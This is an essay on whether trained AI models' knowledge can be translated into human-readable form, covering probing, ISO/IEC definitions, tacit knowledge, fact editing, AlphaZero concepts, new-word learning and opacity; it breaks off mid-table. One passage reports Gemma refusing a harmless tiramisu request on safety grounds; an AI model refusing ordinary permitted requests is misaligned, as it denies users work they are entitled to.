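They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about who made a product, who wrote a book, who married someone, or which record label represents a musician. For each question, they had the model generate 1,000 answers, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The external methods were the model's probability of generating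 the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of answering "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are some of the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct | Generating it | Answering "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
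| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The model would usually answer BMW and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked both correct answers above the four incorrect ones.

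Across all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe found more knowledge than any of the external methods, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though the model never generated a correct one in 1,000 attempts and gave the standard answer a probability below 1%.

The gap also limits what the probe can do in practice, because the probe cannot choose a correct answer that the model never generates. Letting it choose among the 1,000 generated answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

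These results are good evidence that the activations contain information about facts that the models don't express, but weaker evidence that the models know those facts. The probe is given the correct answer and only has to recognise it, which is easier than recalling it. The definition also requires comparison with every external method, but the study tried only three, and a better way of questioning the models might close some of the gap. Unlike the Othello researchers, Gekhman and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the models' answers would change, so the probe may be extracting a ranking that the model never uses.

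## The model as a machine-readable representation of knowledge

The definition of a model partly determines whether a model's knowledge includes a ranking that only a probe can extract. ISO/IEC 22989 defines "model" but has no separate entry for "AI model". ISO/IEC's technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), also known as TS 42119-2, defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". SC 42 prepared the specification with the ISO/IEC subcommittee for software engineering, for people who test AI systems.

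According to a note to the entry, a machine-learning model is one form of AI model, and the knowledge that engineers capture from experts as rules in an expert system is another. The bank's sixteen-parameter network and its written rule about missed payments are therefore both AI models. The specification uses the same phrase to explain the box labelled "Model" at the centre of a diagram from ISO/IEC 22989. The diagram gives a functional view of an AI system. Clause 7 of ISO/IEC (2022) covers this view and includes a part called "Knowledge and learning" (7.3).

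The specification uses the ISO/IEC definition of "knowledge", copying entry 3.1.21 in full. "Machine-readable" means that a computer can process the representation, whether or not a person can. The specification's example of a trained model is the line y = 3 + 7x, which anyone who knows basic algebra can read, but a file of several billion parameters fits the same definition.

### A representation or a product of training

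Entry 3.1.23 of ISO/IEC 22989 defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, such as an object, a process or a set of data. A cardboard model of a house and a weather model both fit this definition. Under the newer definition, a model represents knowledge about things rather than the things themselves. For example, if the office thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the controller's rule represents the office poorly but still accurately represents what the controller retained.

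Other definitions don't mention representation, and describe a model by how people make it or what it does. TS 42119-2 also defines a machine-learning model as a "mathematical construct" that generates inferences or predictions, and a trained model as the result of training. Sun and colleagues collected 43 definitions of AI models and related terms, and found that they fall roughly into these two groups.

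They also trace how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose AI definitions many laws borrow, moved from one group towards the other. In 2022 it described AI models as "actionable representations" of a system's surroundings. By 2024 it defined a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". Sun and colleagues think the OECD had noticed that some programs learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, without learning to predict its results. Such a program has no model of its surroundings in the older sense, although engineers call the program itself a model.

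Sun and colleagues raise a similar objection about large language models, which they say "are not obviously models of anything" in the traditional sense. On their account, the name is mostly inherited. Researchers first proposed neural networks in 1943 as models of networks of brain cells, and transformers came out of language modelling. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was at first a model of its training text. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, makes it a worse model of that text, because the fine-tuned model produces fewer insults than the text contains. But nobody thinks this makes it less of a model. Sun and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned GPT-3, if it is a model of anything, is an imprecise model of the perfect AI assistant.

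This objection is stronger against entry 3.1.23 than against TS 42119-2. An encyclopaedia represents knowledge without being a model of any particular thing. A fine-tuned language model can do the same, retaining a great deal about capitals and platypuses.

It is awkward to describe a fine-tuned model as a model of the perfect assistant, because no such assistant exists to compare it with. The philosophy paper *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* makes a distinction that seems to fit better, between representations that aim to match the world, as beliefs do, and rules or instructions that a system is supposed to follow to bring about a different state. A shopping list is an instruction to buy things, so it isn't wrong when the kitchen cupboard lacks them. Similarly, a fine-tuned model's tendency to avoid insults is more like an instruction than a mistaken description of how people write. If this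 is right, a full translation of the model would contain instructions as well as statements. A reader could check whether a statement about Berlin is true, but would have to judge an instruction to avoid insults by whether it is wise and has any effect.

### Where the representation is

A model's file holds parameters, but the Othello researchers found the board in the activations. Either could be where the representation is.

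Sun and colleagues count something as part of the model if the system needs it to make inferences, training changes it, and it usually stays fixed after release. Weights meet all three criteria. Activations are necessary for inference, but the network doesn't keep them, so they aren't part of the model.

However, the weights alone don't determine what a model represents. A neuron with a weight of 2 and a bias of 18 forecasts the office temperature if its input is hours since the heater came on, but a taxi firm that charges 18 francs plus 2 francs per kilometre could use the same neuron to calculate fares. The meaning of the numbers depends on the architecture, which gives each one its role in the calculation, and on what the inputs and outputs stand for. In the terms of ISO/IEC 22989, a file of weights without that context is only data.

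While the Othello network processes a game, its activations represent where the discs are, which is information about its current input. Its weights represent what it retained from 20 million games, such as how a move flips discs. When Li and colleagues changed the activations, they changed the network's predictions for one position but left the trained network as it was. Changing the weights would have affected every later game.

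The parameters and architecture, connected to the world in a particular way, together represent the model's knowledge. In practice, people still have to look at the activations, because a weight affects the output only through the activations it helps produce. Newell's description of a representation as knowledge plus access fits this well, since the model file holds what the network learned, but getting any of it out requires running the network.

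### Explicit knowledge, conformity and tacit knowledge

A system can hold a rule without storing a statement of it. Budding (2025) explains how in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using a 1990 account by the philosopher Martin Davies.

Explicit knowledge is at one end of Davies's scale. An older question-answering program, for example, stores the statement "Paris is the capital of France", retrieves it when someone asks about the capital, and uses it to answer "Paris". Mere conformity is at the other end, and requires only that the system's outputs match a rule. This is easy to achieve. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils mean a cat. Testing it on a picture of an animal with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule fits better, but even the better rule would only describe the network's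 outputs, without explaining what produces them.

Tacit knowledge is in between. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it stores no statement of the rule, but the rule describes a structure inside the system that causes its behaviour. Two office controllers show how this differs from conformity. Controller A is the neuron with a weight of 2 and a bias of 18. Controller B stores a list of five temperatures and looks up the one for the current hour. Both conform to T = 18 + 2h for the first four hours. An engineer then changes a single number in each, replacing 18 with 12:

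| Hours since the heater came on | Both, before the change | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 26 | 20 | 26 |

All five of A's forecasts fell by 6 degrees because the same number had contributed to all of them. Only one of B's forecasts changed, because each had a separate cause. A has tacit knowledge of the rule, while B only conforms to it.

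This kind of test also answers a worry that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised in 1970 about human grammar. Many different sets of rules fit the same speech, so if speakers can't state their rules, it is unclear what makes one set the real one. On Davies's account, the real set describes what causes the speech inside the speaker, and an intervention can reveal those causes when outputs alone can't.

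Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with either "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they are words about landmarks and cities.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that share a meaning go through a shared mechanism. One mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and another handles every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate.
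- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs also share some physical property that sets off the right mechanism, such as a unit that is active whenever the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower. This has nothing to do with grammar, despite the name.

Davies thought that neural networks that spread each representation over many units fail the last condition. In such a network, the activation pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". No single pattern is common to every mention of coffee, so nothing guarantees that the different patterns all reach the same mechanism.

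### Whether language models meet the conditions

Budding replies that Davies's requirement is too strict. A language model's embedding layer turns words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity is enough for the network to recognise related inputs and process them in related ways, even if no two patterns are identical.

The weaker condition seems reasonable, but it excludes very little, because any model with a well-trained embedding layer meets it, including one that memorises. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person could represent similar words similarly. They could also recite a person's facts but still fail to answer questions about them, so the two tasks don't seem to have shared a mechanism. Budding's case therefore depends on evidence of causal systematicity.

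That evidence comes mainly from a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They began with a sentence the model completed correctly, such as one about where the Eiffel Tower is. Then they did the following:

1. Corrupt the activations until the model no longer gives the right answer.
2. Restore the original activations piece by piece, noting which ones bring the answer back. Certain layers in the middle of the network turned out to matter most.
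3. Change the weights in one of those layers so that it associates the Eiffel Tower with Rome.
4. Ask about the tower in other words, and ask about unrelated things.

The edit usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had stored each sentence separately, like controller B, the edit would have changed only the sentence it was made for. Budding calls the result compelling but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge.

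Neither result was perfect, and a follow-up study makes the evidence harder to interpret. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits worked about as well in other parts of the network, including parts where the tracing in step 2 hadn't located the fact. In Controller A, for example, an engineer can get the same new forecasts by leaving the bias of 18 alone and subtracting 6 from every result, although the subtraction was never part of the controller's rule. So an edit that generalises is good evidence that many answers pass through a shared route, but weaker evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited weights. Budding draws a similar lesson and suggests that a single fact may be spread over several layers.

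The Othello experiments are probably stronger evidence for tacit knowledge of a rule, because the edits worked even on boards the network could not have memorised.

Some philosophers object to calling any of this "knowledge" because tacit knowledge is unlike belief. People are often unaware of their tacit knowledge, and someone can tacitly know a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. Budding sets the objection aside, and ISO/IEC effectively does the same by leaving belief out of its definition.

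### Hard to read or impossible to describe

Budding points out that "tacit" can mean two things, which matter very differently to someone who wants to read a model.

A rule that can be put into words may be tacit only because it is hard to find. Suppose a network has learned that verbs agree with their subjects. Nobody can see this by looking at the weights, but with the right tools researchers might locate the mechanism and describe it in a sentence.

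A structure could also guide the network's behaviour without corresponding to anything people can describe, even in principle. No tool could make such a structure human-readable.

In a footnote, Budding adds that even the second possibility depends partly on the observer. A structure may have no description in everyday language but have one in scientific or technical vocabulary. For example, researchers could use linear probes to read the board from the Othello network almost perfectly once they labelled the discs by owner instead of colour. Many structures that now look meaningless may also become readable with better labels, but success with a board game whose rules researchers already knew is little evidence about structures in a language model.

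### An argument that the knowledge can be translated

If a model is a representation of knowledge, there is a short argument that people should be able to read what it has learned:

1. A trained model represents knowledge.
2. The same knowledge can have different representations.
3. One of these representations is human-readable.
4. So the model's knowledge can be translated into human-readable form.

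The argument works for controller A. Its weight and bias, the equation T = 18 + 2h, and the sentence "The office starts at 18 degrees and warms by 2 degrees an hour" all represent the same rule about the office. An engineer could recover the weight and bias from the sentence. With larger networks, each step of the argument is open to doubt.

**A model may not represent knowledge.** The note in TS 42119-2 counts every machine-learning model as an AI model, and hence as a representation of knowledge, whatever its training produced. Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to abstract. The results were machine-learning models under the specification's own entry because they generated predictions. But under a strict reading of entry 3.1.21, the stored strings were not knowledge, so the note conflicts with that definition in this case.

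Commercial language models train on far more text than they could store, which is convincing evidence that each model as a whole has abstracted something. It doesn't show that any particular answer comes from an abstracted rule, because a model can conform to a rule for years before someone tries an input that breaks it. If a model only conforms to a rule, a sentence stating that rule may predict its outputs quite well, but it isn't a translation of anything in the model. A regulator who read "mostly woolly means sheep" as a description of the grass network would be mistaken, because the sentence describes the photographs in the test.

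**Know-how may be lost when it is restated as rules.** The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. If every skilled act required consulting a rule first, then choosing and applying the rule would also take skill, which would require another rule, without end. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side stays upright by steering into a curve. For a given lean, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quarters the curvature. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

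Polanyi also wrote of tacit knowledge, but he meant knowledge that people can't put into words, whereas Davies's definition concerns the causes inside a system. The objection is that much of what a network retains is a skill, like cycling. A page of text about wool and faces wouldn't pass on a network's ability to recognise sheep.

One reply is that the formula failed to teach cycling because a human reader could not use it. An engineer could build the same formula into the controller of a self-balancing bicycle to help keep it upright. So a restatement can preserve what a skilled system does without giving a human reader the skill. Another reply is that an auditor rarely needs the skill. The bank's regulator wants to find out how the model treats people who have recently changed jobs, and doesn't need to score loan applications by hand. Both replies work well for a rule that fits in a formula,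 but they help less with the sheep example, because any description short enough to read will probably leave out many of the small visual differences that the network relies on, and some of its mistakes may come from the differences left out.

**The human-readable form may not exist.** The argument depends on a form that people can understand and apply, and it's quite possible that a model has no complete form of this kind. Anyone can write out a network as a very long formula made of multiplications and additions, but this only restates the network in familiar symbols. A reader who got through one parameter a second without sleeping would need more than 250 years to read the formula for a model with 8 billion parameters, and would still not understand it.

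In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that connectionist and classical theories of the human mind both include states that represent something, but that only classical theories are committed to representations built from parts that combine as words do in a sentence. This contrast gives one reason to doubt that a network's knowledge can be made human-readable. If the network's representations lack such parts, whoever translates them into sentences has to supply the structure, and may supply structure that isn't in the network.

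A photograph has no grammar either, yet people often describe photographs accurately. Their descriptions are incomplete, but that may be acceptable if they cover what the reader needs. People can also learn new words when the existing ones don't fit, as doctors and wine tasters do. But anyone can invent a name for any pattern of activations, and the name makes the pattern readable only if people can learn to tell when it applies and what follows from it.

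Even if all three premises are true, there may be a readable form that no one can find. The bank's encrypted loan file has a readable original, but a loan officer without the key can't get to it. Researchers are in a much better position, because trained networks aren't encrypted and researchers can run them, alter them and watch every activation. But they still need a method for getting from the parameters to a readable sentence, and some way to recognise the right one.

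## What human-readable means, and for whom

The argument that a model's knowledge can be translated assumed that the knowledge has a human-readable form. People mean at least four different things by "human-readable". They may mean that anyone can open the model and look at its contents, or that its parts stand for things with familiar names, such as a borrower's debts. They may mean that one person can take in the whole of it. Or they may mean that a person can use it to work out what the model will output. A simple rule is readable in every one of these senses, but other things are readable in some and not in others:

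| | Open to inspection | Familiar symbols | Short enough to survey | A person can predict the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office rule, T = 18 + 2h | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large language model with downloadable parameters | Yes | No | No | No |
| A loan decision tree with a million branches | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rule 30, run for 48 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on paper |
| The grass network, offered only through a website | No | No | No | Mostly |

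A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. If every loan applicant answers 19 questions, the tree has 524,288 paths, each ending in a decision. A loan officer can follow one applicant's path in a few minutes and get the same result as the computer. But reading every path, at ten seconds each, would take two months nonstop. A regulator who asks how the bank treats people who have recently changed jobs may need to read nearly all of them, because questions about jobs could come up anywhere in the tree.

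Rule 30, one of the cellular automata in the epiplexity experiments, fits on a small card, but a person has to apply it 3,072 times to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. That takes most of an hour on squared paper, and hardly anyone could do it in their head. Users of the grass network can't see any of its parameters, but anyone who has noticed that it outputs "sheep" for green photographs can predict most of its outputs.

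### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

The ISO/IEC technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (September 2025), has terms for some of these differences. A program can obtain only the outputs of a "closed box". An "opaque box" lacks "intrinsic interpretability", which means that it does not hold its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way".

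The specification gives "black box" as another name for both closed and opaque boxes, which is a good reason to avoid it. When a company publishes a model's parameters, the model is no longer a closed box, but it is still opaque. A three-line formula that a bank keeps on a private server is a closed box that isn't opaque.

In a note, ISO/IEC explains that intrinsic interpretability takes more than access, and that "a structure of millions of parameters" is not usually an intelligible form. The word "usually" seems right, because some large structures are easy to understand. One sentence can explain how to use a telephone directory with a million entries, because every entry follows the same pattern. The parameters of a trained network rarely follow a pattern that a reader can learn once and apply everywhere.

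The specification's term for the last column of the table is "simulatability", people's ability to take the information provided and apply the criteria mentally to get the output. The word "mentally" excludes even the bank's sixteen-parameter network, since few people can compute 1 / (1 + e^−z) in their heads. People can also reproduce a model's outputs without understanding the model. With a calculator, anyone can get the network's output for an applicant without noticing that extra debt raises one applicant's predicted risk and lowers another's.

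### Seventeen million checked lines

A text may be hard to read even if every symbol in it has an exact meaning and every step is written out. A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, meets both conditions but is 17 million lines long. The hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, on 20 November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

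The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the files without errors, two programs had confirmed that the files prove exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Only the vetting required a person to read any mathematics. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the proof, the whole claim is in two of the 175,187 files. A reader can learn what has been proved from those two files and rely on the checkers for the rest.

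Reading the rest at one line a second would take more than six months without sleep. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports computer checks of it too. Reading that version at the same speed would take 21 hours, so a determined person could at least look at every line.

Length was only part of the difficulty. The online map uses a program to guess which area of mathematics each of the original files belongs to, and its guesses agree with a language model's about half the time. This suggests that even the subject of a file can be hard to identify when every symbol in it has an exact definition, though the program may just be poor at the task.

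Mathematicians who are sure the proof is correct still treat understanding it as work to be done. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to research that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof", and Alpöge was still working to understand the argument when he released it. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to help write a guide that aims to give "a human-readable account". The version of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The guide is presumably much easier to follow than the Lean files, but anyone who wants certainty has to rely on the files.

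A shorter summary, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), describes the proof in three steps. Arithmetic gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes, analysis turns the bound into a region without zeros, and a symmetry then forces the zeros onto the line. Many people can follow the order of these steps, but the first step uses tools such as theta lifts and Galois representations, which only specialists understand.

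The bank's regulator is in a worse position than the mathematicians, who can skip 17 million lines because the statement those lines prove is short and the checkers have confirmed it. Nobody has a short statement of what the bank's model does, so if the regulator skips the parameters, the regulator can only test the model's outputs.

### Different readers

TS 6254 defines explainability in terms of "a given human audience", so an explanation that works for one person may fail for another. ISO/IEC contrasts developers, who can change the system and need explanations of its inner workings, with end users, who need explanations of things they can understand and control.

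The sixteen-parameter network gave the applicant with two missed payments a 63% chance of default. A useful explanation for that applicant would be: "If you miss no payments for the next year and your other circumstances stay the same, this figure will fall to 25%. Paying off all your debts today would only bring it down to 59%." Both figures follow from the network's parameters, but the applicant can understand them without knowing that it has neurons. An engineer who wants to know why debt matters so little would instead have to look at how neurons B and C offset neuron A.

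The specification allows an explanation for end users to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. That tradeoff is reasonable for an applicant deciding what to do about a loan, but it would be a bad one for the regulator, who needs an explanation that also covers people unlike this applicant.

### When the reader lacks the concept

The applicant and the regulator already know what debts and missed payments are. But a model might also learn something its readers have no concept for. Chess is a good place to look for this, because people have studied it for centuries and computers now play it far better than any person.

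AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They assumed that a weighted sum of the network's activations can measure how strongly a concept is present in a position, and searched for such sums as follows:

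1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagree about the best move.
2. In each position, compare the sequence of moves that the search prefers with worse ones. Find a weighted sum, using as few activations as possible, that separates the preferred sequence from the others at every step.
3. Find out whether another network can learn the concept. Train an early version of AlphaZero, which rarely picks the right move in positions that illustrate the concept, on some of these positions and test it on others.
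4. Discard the concept if activations from grandmasters' games can account for it as well as activations from AlphaZero's games can.

Step 3 removed 97.6% of the candidates and step 4 removed 27.1% of those that remained, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

The researchers then tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then went through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

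| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, its natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreats to e3. This reaches the same position, except that the black pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better if the pawn is on h6, but is lost if it is on h7. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on this concept.

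The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. One of the failures involved giving up material for more space. Before the lesson, one player found AlphaZero's move in such a puzzle. Afterwards, the player rejected the right move in a new puzzle because Black could try to hold on to the extra material with a rook. In AlphaZero's calculations, that rook ends up on a bad square.

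Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much such an average varies by chance. Theirs looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so the players probably did improve.

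It is less clear why. When the researchers trained the early version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept puzzles with random positions from its games, but they didn't give any grandmaster random positions to practise on. The players may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for such moves. Training a few more grandmasters on equally hard but unrelated puzzles would help settle the matter, although there aren't many players at this level to recruit.

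Even if the players learned the concepts, nobody has written them down. The method produces a weighted sum and a set of puzzles, but no description. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. A club player could hardly use that description to find a move. The puzzles seem to have helped four of the best players in the world predict what AlphaZero would do, but it is unknown whether they would help anyone else.

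### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose this more generally in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and recommend coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

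One reason to coin new words for what a model has learned is that familiar words can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the neuron responds to what people call sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that what it responds to may differ from sentiment in ways they haven't found yet. Another reason is that people tend to coin words at a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table, because they would almost never use it. New words can also be combined with existing ones, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

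An obvious objection to new words is that a long description in existing words can replace them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but think it would often be too cumbersome to use. This is a good argument for new words, but it makes the paper's title look too strong, because if they are right, a missing word only makes a model's knowledge inconvenient to read.

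They also argue that the gap won't close by itself as models improve. A model that does things no person can do will probably have more concepts that people lack, as AlphaZero seems to.

To add a word to a language model, the researchers add a new token to its vocabulary, put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", and train only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it, until the model responds as they want. All the other parameters stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

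In one early experiment, researchers asked Google's language model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had, on average, only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. A new word trained to mean "different from the previous answer" made the guesses much more varied. That word taught the model a human concept. To put one of the model's own concepts into a word, the researchers trained another word on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits its tendency to give refusals its lowest ratings. The effect was modest, with Gemma rating "extremely good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

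In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma 3. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the new word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

They then asked the model what the new words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training had included no descriptions of the word. To check these descriptions, the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of its word. The descriptions produced 83% of the change on average, but they varied a lot. For example, the word for answers that constantly use "like" worked perfectly, but its description achieved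 only 32%. The best single-word synonym for each concept did much worse than the descriptions, averaging 39%.

When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer", and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model. Nobody could see why the word worked, and the researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". "Lack" is a common English word, but its dictionary meaning wouldn't lead a reader to expect shorter answers.

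Most of these experiments used concepts that people already had, so the researchers could tell whether the model's description was right. In a harder case, they trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. The word got them more of these answers, but as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge about new words in general, being able to ask for something doesn't explain what it is. Putting a description into a prompt has a similar limitation, because it tests how a model responds to the description, and "lack" passes that test fairly well. To find out whether people understand a new word, researchers would have to test people, as they did with the grandmasters, and see whether those who have learned the word can predict the model's answers in new cases.

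## Why deep neural networks are opaque

A network whose parameters have been published is no longer a closed box, but it can still be opaque, for several different reasons.

### Opacity to whom, and for how long

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep their systems secret. Most people lack the skill to read code. And machine learning adjusts many numbers at once, in a way that doesn't match how people reason, so even an expert with full access may be unable to follow the result.

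If a bank published every weight in its model, the model would no longer be secret, but its training data still would be. People who can't read code still wouldn't understand the model, though a regulator could hire someone who can. Publication also wouldn't reduce the mismatch between how the model computes and how people reason.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a stricter definition in 2009. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes his wording, in which a process is opaque to a person at a time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given their nature. A published language model with 8 billion parameters seems to qualify if every parameter is relevant, since reading them all would take 250 years. But if researchers found a short and accurate account of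 how the model reaches its answers, most individual parameters would stop being relevant, just as a person can understand why an office is warm without knowing the position of every air molecule. Size alone therefore doesn't prove that a model is essentially opaque.

In 2020, Kathleen Creel, also a philosopher, distinguished three levels of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm the whole system carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with a particular input and machine. Publishing the weights helps most with run transparency, because anyone who has the model and an applicant's details can rerun the calculation and record every activation, although another machine may round some numbers differently. The code is also easy to publish, but it doesn't contain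 the rule the network uses to tell risky borrowers from safe ones. Nobody knows that rule, so the network isn't functionally transparent.

Müller adds "deep opacity", which not even an expert can remove because it concerns what someone might one day learn from a dataset. An analyst can find out what today's methods reveal about the people in a dataset, but not what future methods will reveal, or what someone could learn by combining the dataset with another. The weights of a model trained on patients' letters are data too, so publishing them would not remove the deep opacity and would let more people try to extract information about the patients.

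Müller's "cannot possibly know" is too strong to cover all data, as one of Müller's own examples shows. Suppose a bank asks borrowers whether they have ever missed a payment. Each borrower secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise lets a second toss decide the answer. Borrowers who have missed a payment say yes three times in four, and the others say yes one time in four. A recorded yes can therefore at most triple the odds that a borrower missed a payment, whatever method anyone invents later. Few datasets have such a guarantee, so Müller's point still applies to most data.

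### Why the numbers are hard to follow

Burrell's mismatch has several technical causes, and scale is the most obvious. Scale can make a system hard to understand even when people wrote every line. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) write that the rules in early expert systems became too complex for users to follow, and computer scientists began studying how to make such systems comprehensible. A reader can still examine an expert system one rule at a time, but a network is much harder to divide into parts that make sense separately.

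One reason is **distributed representation**, in which several neurons together represent each property and each neuron helps to represent several properties. Suppose two neurons without a squeezing curve receive an applicant's missed payments, m, and debt share, d. One computes m + d and the other computes m − d. For the applicant with two missed payments and debts of 60% of income, their activations are 2.6 and 1.4. The next layer can recover m by adding the activations and halving the result, and d by subtracting the second from the first and halving. Neither neuron alone represents missed payments or debt share, so an observer who studies the neurons separately will probably find neither, even though one who knows the scheme can calculate both exactly.

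Another cause is **nonlinear interaction**. In the sixteen-parameter loan network, additional debt raises one applicant's predicted risk and lowers another's. This happens because the squeezing curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at its ends, so a neuron's response to debt depends on everything else about the applicant. These figures show how strongly a small increase in debt pushes the output neuron's total up or down through each neuron, per unit of debt share:

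| Route | Two missed payments | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Through neuron A | +0.82 | +0.32 |
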